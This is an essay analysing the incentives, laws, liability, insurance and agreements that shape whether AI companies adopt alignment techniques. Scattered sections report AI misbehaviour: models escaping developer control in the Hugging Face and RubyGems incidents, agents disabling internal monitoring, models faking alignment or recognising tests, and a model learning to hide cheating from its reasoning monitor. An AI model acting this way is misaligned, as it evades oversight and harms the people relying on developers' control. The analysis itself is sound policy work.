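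A lack of skills alone probably won't stop a leading company from adopting an alignment technique. OpenAI learned to recruit and manage the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers, and its rivals also adopted human feedback once the benefits were clear. Smaller developers may struggle more to find alignment specialists. Anthropic was probably the world's largest employer of AI safety talent in 2024, according to *Have we already lost?*, an online essay about the prospects for AI safety.

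### When the benefit goes to others

Suppose three AI companies are each worth 100, and any company that speeds up its research adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. Each company then has an expected loss of 1, so a company that wins customers worth 2 by speeding up comes out ahead by 1. If all three speed up, none gains customers and each has an expected loss of 3. People outside the companies could lose far more. The same incentives discourage companies from adopting techniques that prevent rare catastrophes rather than everyday errors that annoy customers.

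*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, while if they all follow the pace that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

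The 75% risk at full speed is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures aren't forecasts. The model is more useful for comparing causes. At 75%, competition for the lead accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, and the failure to count rivals' losses accounts for the rest. (The split depends on which cause is removed first, so this is the average of the two orders.) If the risk at full speed is 25%, competition accounts for 44%. Gan leaves out losses to the public, and including them would make the total externality larger.

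In this model, if every company uses 25% of its computing for safety research instead of 5%, the risk in the race falls only from 75% to 53.6%. This result also depends on assumptions, especially that extra safety research has diminishing returns. A breakthrough that made safety research much more productive could reduce the risk more.

There is some evidence that people behave this way in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A simple game can't show how executives would act with billions of dollars and their own safety at stake, but the result suggests that a company may drop an alignment technique because it has fallen behind, even if its view of the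 danger hasn't changed.

### Alignment that buyers can't check

Customers can see whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would behave differently if its input suggested that nobody was watching. A technique that removes hidden deception may therefore earn a company very little, even if it works well. One candidate is representation engineering, in which developers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

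The developer may not be able to check whether its model is aligned either. A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many existing methods. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is aligned can't honestly advertise it as aligned. Better tests would show the developer what it has built and give buyers a reason to pay for an aligned model.

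### Doubt about whether a technique works

Before an accident, a company can easily picture a faster rival beating it to market, or its precautions proving unnecessary. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* suggests that this is why companies skip precautions they later wish they had taken. Doubt about the technique itself makes them more likely to skip it.

Suppose a technique costs 10, has a 40% chance of working, and is worth 20 to the company if it works. Its expected benefit is only 8, so the company turns it down. If a test costing 1 could reveal whether the technique works, the company should run it, because it would then have a 40% chance of gaining 10, for an expected profit of 3 after the cost of the test. Outside researchers often can't run such a test because they lack access to the largest models or enough computing power, so the company has to do it, and it has many other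 ideas to try. Each technique it adopts also needs staff to maintain it and may slow the model down.

This barrier would affect AI debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Proponents hope that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. As far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into a highly capable general-purpose AI.

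Companies may be right to wait for better evidence. *Have we already lost?* says that none of several ambitious alignment research programmes, including work on AI scientists without goals, has had major success. Mills reports that researchers haven't found a technical way to control the most advanced models. For those models, the main obstacle at present is that there may be no known fix to adopt.

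### Cheap techniques can fail together

Dung and Mai treat low willingness to pay for safety as one of seven conditions in which an alignment technique can fail. The other six are technical problems:

- AI capabilities advance suddenly or very far.
- A model pretends to be aligned during training.
- Several AIs collude.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
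- Checking a task is about as hard as doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

They judged seven techniques against this list. The last column counts how many of the six technical problems could defeat each one.

| Technique | How it works | Would low willingness to pay stop it? | Technical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers | No | 5 |
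| AI feedback | An AI rates answers using written principles | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | No | 6 |
| Debate | AIs argue and a person judges | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust internal patterns | No | 2 |
| Scientist AI | An AI explains but has no goals | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People divide tasks among weaker AIs | Yes | 1 |

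The techniques that companies are most willing to pay for mostly share the same weaknesses. If three techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they always fail in the same situations, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third techniques add nothing. A company could therefore adopt every cheap technique available and be much less safe than it would be if the techniques failed independently.

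Representation engineering is a partial exception, since it is inexpensive and has only two technical weaknesses. Combining it with debate would leave only one problem that affects both, dangerous behaviour in new situations. Nobody knows yet whether the combination works in practice.

The ratings are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call them highly uncertain. The ratings also aren't fully consistent with the discussion. In the table, iterated amplification has no problem with deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the discussion that it may be prone to both.

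### Why adoption could be easier than in older cases

Very few organisations have to act. In September 2026 six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) develop leading models, and the sixth is the chip maker Nvidia. Chinese developers are not on that list, but even with them there would be far fewer organisations than owners of .com domains.

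AI companies can also change their products quickly. When a company improves a model on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once. By contrast, an old phone may never receive a security update, and a landlord may keep a boiler for 15 years.

AI developers bear part of the risk themselves. A CFC producer was no more exposed to a thinner ozone layer than anyone else, but an AI's escape from its developer's control is likely to start on the developer's own computers. Developers therefore have a private reason to adopt techniques against escape, sabotage and deception, but less reason to prevent customers from using AI to harm other people.

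### Why it could be harder

AI may advance so quickly that techniques adopted at the usual pace arrive too late. Researchers measure progress partly by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. At that rate, the tasks would become more than 90 times longer in three years, about as long as OpenAI took to go from a working watermark to announcing its release. The trend may not last that long, but a technique that takes three years to spread could easily arrive after the models it was designed for are obsolete.

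Customers and outside researchers also have less influence over models that companies use only internally. They can't complain about a model they never see, or switch to a rival because of it. Mills adds that companies could keep their strongest models internal and still give outsiders access through products for fields such as business and science. Buyers would then see what the AI produced but couldn't examine how it behaved.

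Internal use also removes some of the competitive pressure against safety. Leike points out that an AI doing alignment research doesn't have to win customers, so a large performance tax may be affordable. If the computing for this research cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that only to 11%. The company would still lose time, though, and the cost could become excessive if each generation of models added its own tax to the last.

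OpenAI already lists alignment tests and close monitoring as its safeguards for models used internally. But outsiders mostly have to trust that a company applies such measures properly.

### How close are open-weight models?

Careful companies can't protect everyone if a careless one can build an equally dangerous AI. Open-weight models are the hardest case, since their developers can't control what people do with downloaded copies.

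Raschka measured how long ago the best public closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026 the answer was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Other estimates vary with the test:

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
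| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests from some time after January 2025, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Open-weight models may do better on public tests because some of the questions end up in their training data. The full lag is probably longer, since Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful models that they haven't released.

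If these estimates are roughly right, an alignment technique that only the leading companies use protects the public for several months to perhaps a year, until similar capabilities are available without it. That time could be valuable if defenders use it to fix software or prepare for other dangers, but it would be worth much less against a danger that has no defence.

Open-weight developers have good reason to adopt training that makes a model more useful, and everyone who downloads the model gets the benefit. They can therefore spread cheap training changes more easily than closed companies can, but they have little power to enforce continuous checks such as monitoring.

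Gan suggests that openness could even make the race safer. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have less reason to hurry. But Gan notes that companies publish late and keep some research private. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that a common definition of open-source AI requires.

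### Would companies adopt any good, cheap method?

Some people who follow alignment research think almost all of the difficulty lies in inventing a good method. In their view, the heads of AI companies have enough private doubts about safety that they would probably adopt an effective method if given one. Perfect adoption may be impossible, but even a 60% chance that the leading company uses the method could be well worth having.

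Human feedback and Anthropic's filters were both adopted without a law requiring them, which supports this view. But it applies only to a method that clearly works and costs little, and such a method already avoids most of the barriers. The evidence for alignment methods is seldom that clear. Many help somewhat but fail under attack, and companies tend to favour methods from their own researchers. OpenAI also held back a text watermark even though it was cheap to run.

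The argument is also mainly about the leading company. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades varied widely between companies, so a method that the leader adopts may not reach the others. It seems reasonable to expect the top few companies to adopt a technique that is cheap, proven and popular with customers. Past experience gives much less reason to expect them to adopt a technique that lacks even one of these qualities.

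### Could safety research increase the risk?

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an online essay, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The essay argues that without regulation, only careful companies adopt new safety techniques, which slow them down and let careless companies take the lead. The careless companies' better models would then attract investment and speed up their research, widening the gap.

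The argument is logically possible. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI. The risk of disaster is 10% if the careful company wins and 40% if the careless one does, for an average of 25%. A new technique halves the careful company's risk to 5%, but slows it so much that it wins only 30% of the time. The overall risk is then

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%.

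The technique can work and still leave the world less safe, but only if the careful company's chance of winning falls below about 43%. If the technique takes few resources and the company still wins 48% of the time, the overall risk drops to 23.2%. The risk also falls if the careless company adopts part of the technique. If doing so lowers that company's own risk from 40% to 30%, the overall risk is 22.5%, even when the careful company wins only 30% of the time.

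The essay calls its premise that careful companies develop AI more slowly "perhaps the weakest", and recent evidence is against it. Anthropic received the highest overall safety grade from the Future of Life Institute, and its Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models in Raschka's comparison on 3 December, while some of the companies with the worst grades were behind. This is a small sample, and Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause earlier in the year, perhaps to avoid the loss of speed that the essay describes. Still, Anthropic has so far kept its lead while being more careful than its rivals.

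Carelessness can also slow a company down, as OpenAI's security failures did in 2026. The essay accepts that such setbacks might favour careful companies, but argues that an advanced misaligned AI could avoid causing them by hiding its aims until it was too late. It adds that business customers might prefer safer companies, for instance to avoid data leaks, but that the risks these customers care about may have little to do with catastrophe.

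The essay's claim that adoption will be uneven without regulation is better supported, since the grades suggest it already is. But the essay's argument applies mainly to techniques that take a careful company a lot of time. Research that makes an existing technique cheaper, as Anthropic's did for its filters, reduces the disadvantage of being careful and makes other companies more likely to follow.

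## Rules and agreements that could force adoption

Outside pressure matters when a technique costs a company more than it brings in, since a company needs no law to make it adopt one that pays for itself. Laws and lawsuits can penalize companies that don't use the technique, outside testing can help a safe model earn more, and agreements can stop rivals from taking advantage of a careful company. All of these have helped other fixes spread, but under conditions that AI may not meet.

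### Duties on frontier developers

The EU, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable models. All three laws require a company to plan for severe risks, but none requires a particular alignment technique.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the models could cause large-scale harm. The risks include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, but each company still sets its own risk thresholds and chooses its safeguards.

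California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

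| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, in most cases | Developers with a model trained on over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
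| Must the company reduce the risk? | Yes, by means it chooses | It must follow its own plan | It must follow its own plan |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A company can therefore satisfy SB 53 by faithfully following a weak plan, while the EU can object that the safeguards themselves are inadequate. None of these laws requires a particular technique. The EU's duty to mark AI-written text comes closest, but it accepts any method that works well enough.

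The penalties differ even more than the duties. Suppose a company with a turnover of $40 billion would lose $600 million by delaying a model for two months of safety work. The largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion, so the delay is worthwhile if the company thinks that skipping the work carries more than a 50% chance of the full fine. In New York, even a guaranteed fine of $3 million would not change its decision. The state laws will have to work mainly through publicity and through written promises that courts can enforce.

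### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also demand access to a model and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. But the office is small, and before its powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

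In October the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and at three organisations that an Anthropic model had accessed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office had already judged the documents volunteered by both companies to be insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies, and neither company immediately commented on the planned investigations.

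The companies may have a good defence, because the break-ins happened during testing. The preamble to the EU AI Act says its rules do not apply to product testing before release. The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the law becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission goes further and says a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

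The wording seems to favour the companies when a model has been used only in tests. The Commission's case is stronger for models that staff already use in daily work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. It also notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. If courts decide that all testing is exempt, the Act will not cover the stage at which these escapes happened.

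In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October. Each demand is more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also plans to question executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public.

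### Making developers pay for harm

Liability turns an external cost into a private one by making a company compensate the people it harms. In the earlier example, a fix costs a company 10 and is worth 4 to it and 20 to other people. If the company had to pay for all the harm the fix would prevent, the fix would be worth 24 to it, so it would adopt. If victims recovered only a quarter of their losses, the fix would be worth 4 + 5 = 9 to the company, and it would refuse unless their recovery rose above 30%.

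Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a $200 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. But a company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only $100 million to it, which is less than it costs.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about safety, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability often matters in liability cases, and each publicised escape makes it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have expected the next one.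 OpenAI responded that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more than the penalty.

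Laws against deception punish a company for breaking its promises about safety, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety plan.

### What insurers cover

Insurance could spread the cost of accidents and encourage precautions, since insurers can charge less to companies that take them. But insurers have been moving to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use such exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

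Some insurers sell specialised cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Such policies are better suited to a faulty chatbot than to a model that escapes its developer's control.

Insurers worry most that many claims could arrive together. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and set aside $100 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it can fail for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to buy insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds their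 coverage, but AI developers have no equivalent scheme.

### Outside tests and incident reports

Better tests could give buyers a reason to pay for an aligned model, but only if the tests separate aligned models from misaligned ones. Suppose half of all models are aligned, and 95% of those pass. If only 20% of misaligned models pass, then 95/(95 + 20), or 83%, of the models that pass are aligned. If misaligned models can recognise the test and behave well during it, 90% of them might pass. Only 51% of the models that pass would then be aligned, compared with 50% of all models, so a certificate would give buyers almost no information.

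Testers also need access and independence. The EU has adopted rules, published on EUR-Lex, for how developers must give the Commission access to their models and how the Commission can appoint outside experts. The practical standards are still being developed. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought experts' advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models.

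Incident reports are useful even when nobody can test for alignment, because they show which precautions failed. Companies have reasons to keep such failures quiet, and California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it acknowledged to investigators. A legal duty to report incidents helps only if companies obey it. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, but Soares reports that it did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

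The definitions of a reportable incident leave gaps too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. An escape that hurts nobody counts mainly if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Near misses offer lessons without the harm of a disaster, so a better rule would cover every unauthorised escape.

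### Agreements between companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when competing AI companies would invest enough in safety. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so, gains more when everyone cooperates, and fears the result when nobody does. It is also more likely to cooperate if it would lose little by cooperating alone and gain little by taking advantage of a rival that cooperates.

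Suppose two companies are deciding whether to spend two months on safety tests. Each gets 10 if both test and 6 if neither does. If only one tests, it gets 2 and its rival gets 9. A company that thinks its rival will test with probability *p* should test when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*),

which means *p* must exceed 80%. If testing alone yielded 5 instead of 2, for instance because customers rewarded it, 50% would be enough. But if the rival that skipped the tests got 12 instead of 9, no amount of trust would work, and the agreement would need a penalty of more than 2 to hold.

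Companies could build trust by sharing test methods and letting outsiders check them. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research and more openness to oversight. Private standards can become binding when someone controls access to customers. For example, the forum of browser makers and certificate issuers made DNSSEC checks compulsory for issuers, and browsers can stop trusting an issuer that breaks the rules. Large cloud companies could in principle refuse to host models that lack agreed safeguards, but several of them also sell their own models.

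Competition law makes it much riskier for companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might also prevent a coordinated pause in AI.

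Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause and wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for a waiver. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements.

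AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree to release fewer new products may also find it easier to keep prices high. A narrower approach would let companies share safety research and incident reports freely but leave decisions about pace to a government. American law already treats registered research ventures more leniently, and companies can share a test for deception without agreeing on release dates.

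### Chips and markets as leverage between states

Restricting access to AI chips could pressure countries to join an AI agreement, as trade restrictions did under the Montreal Protocol. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments could therefore deny chips to any country that refused to join.

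Suppose a country would lose 6 by joining because its AI companies would have to slow down. If it would lose 8 from being cut off from chips, it joins. A country that makes most of its own chips might lose only 2 from being cut off, so it stays out. China is the obvious candidate for such a country, and the threat gives it another reason to build up its own chip industry, which weakens the threat over time. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, yet a Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed model in December 2026. Smuggling helps China get chips despite the restrictions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

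Control over market access is a broader lever, because a developer has no other way to sell to European customers. The EU can already order a model off its market, but this does little about models that a company uses only internally or open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It also wouldn't deter a government that doesn't care about foreign sales, for instance because it wants AI for its military.

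Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheats. Scientists could detect banned CFC-11 in the air from another country, but training a model leaves no such trace. Large data centres are easier to find, because they use a lot of power and are visible in satellite images. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record part of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare these records with the developer's account of its training runs. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips and inspectors checked 300 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of finding at least one chip used in that run.

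This only works if inspectors know where the chips are and nobody has tampered with the records. Training is also harder to recognise than it was in 2023, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on very large training runs before they could verify a complete pause. They could not tell from the chips whether the resulting model was aligned.

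### Objections to compulsory rules

*Rules may keep a poor technique in use.* American safety rules, for example, kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of the market while Germans were buying them. The Montreal Protocol mostly avoided this problem by limiting harmful chemicals and letting companies choose the substitutes. Lawmakers can copy that approach for AI only where they can measure the harm, for instance by counting successful attacks on a weapons filter.

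Rules may reward paperwork, and SB 53 is open to this objection. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly argues that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the EU's AI Act. Norway's methane record suggests that rules on what companies do can work, though its offshore fields also made limiting emissions easier. Published plans still have some value as evidence in court when a company breaks them.

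*Rules may favour large companies, which can afford lawyers.* Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the EU's privacy law took effect, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. The drop in suppliers faded within months. California and New York limit this problem by imposing their main duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. An antitrust exemption for the leading companies would be much more likely to entrench them.

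*Rules may push work abroad.* American CFC producers lost ground to European ones after the United States banned most CFC sprays on its own. A rule on sales is harder to escape than a rule on production, because it applies wherever the seller operates. Carbon border charges rely on this. OpenAI responded to the EU's marking rules by announcing a watermark for the EU rather than leaving that market. Rules on internal research are easier to avoid, since a company could move its training to another country, so they would need agreement between the main countries with frontier developers.

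### A rule needs something to check

Officials can enforce a ban on CFCs by inspecting refrigerators. Most alignment methods involve nothing as definite to inspect, although several precautions around a model do.

| Possible requirement | Could a law specify it? | Could an inspector check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Train research models without live internet access | Yes | Yes, by examining the network |
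| Block requests for help with weapons | Mostly | Partly, by trying to get past the filter |
| Monitor models that staff use internally | Yes | Partly, since OpenAI's agents have managed to disable monitoring |
| Train models on human feedback | Yes | Yes, but this doesn't show that the model is aligned |
| Make the model pursue what its users intend | Only in general terms | No reliable test exists for the most capable models |

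Containment is therefore the best fix to require today. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could restrict models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems. OpenAI already trains its frontier models without live internet access, so containment is feasible. A rule for all developers would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping it.

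A premature rule about a model's aims could do harm. Suppose a law forbade the release of any model whose written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. A developer could comply by training the model until such reasoning disappeared. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tried something close to this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they heavily penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without showing the intention in its written reasoning. Such a model would pass the legal test, and its developer would lose one of the few ways to notice the problem.
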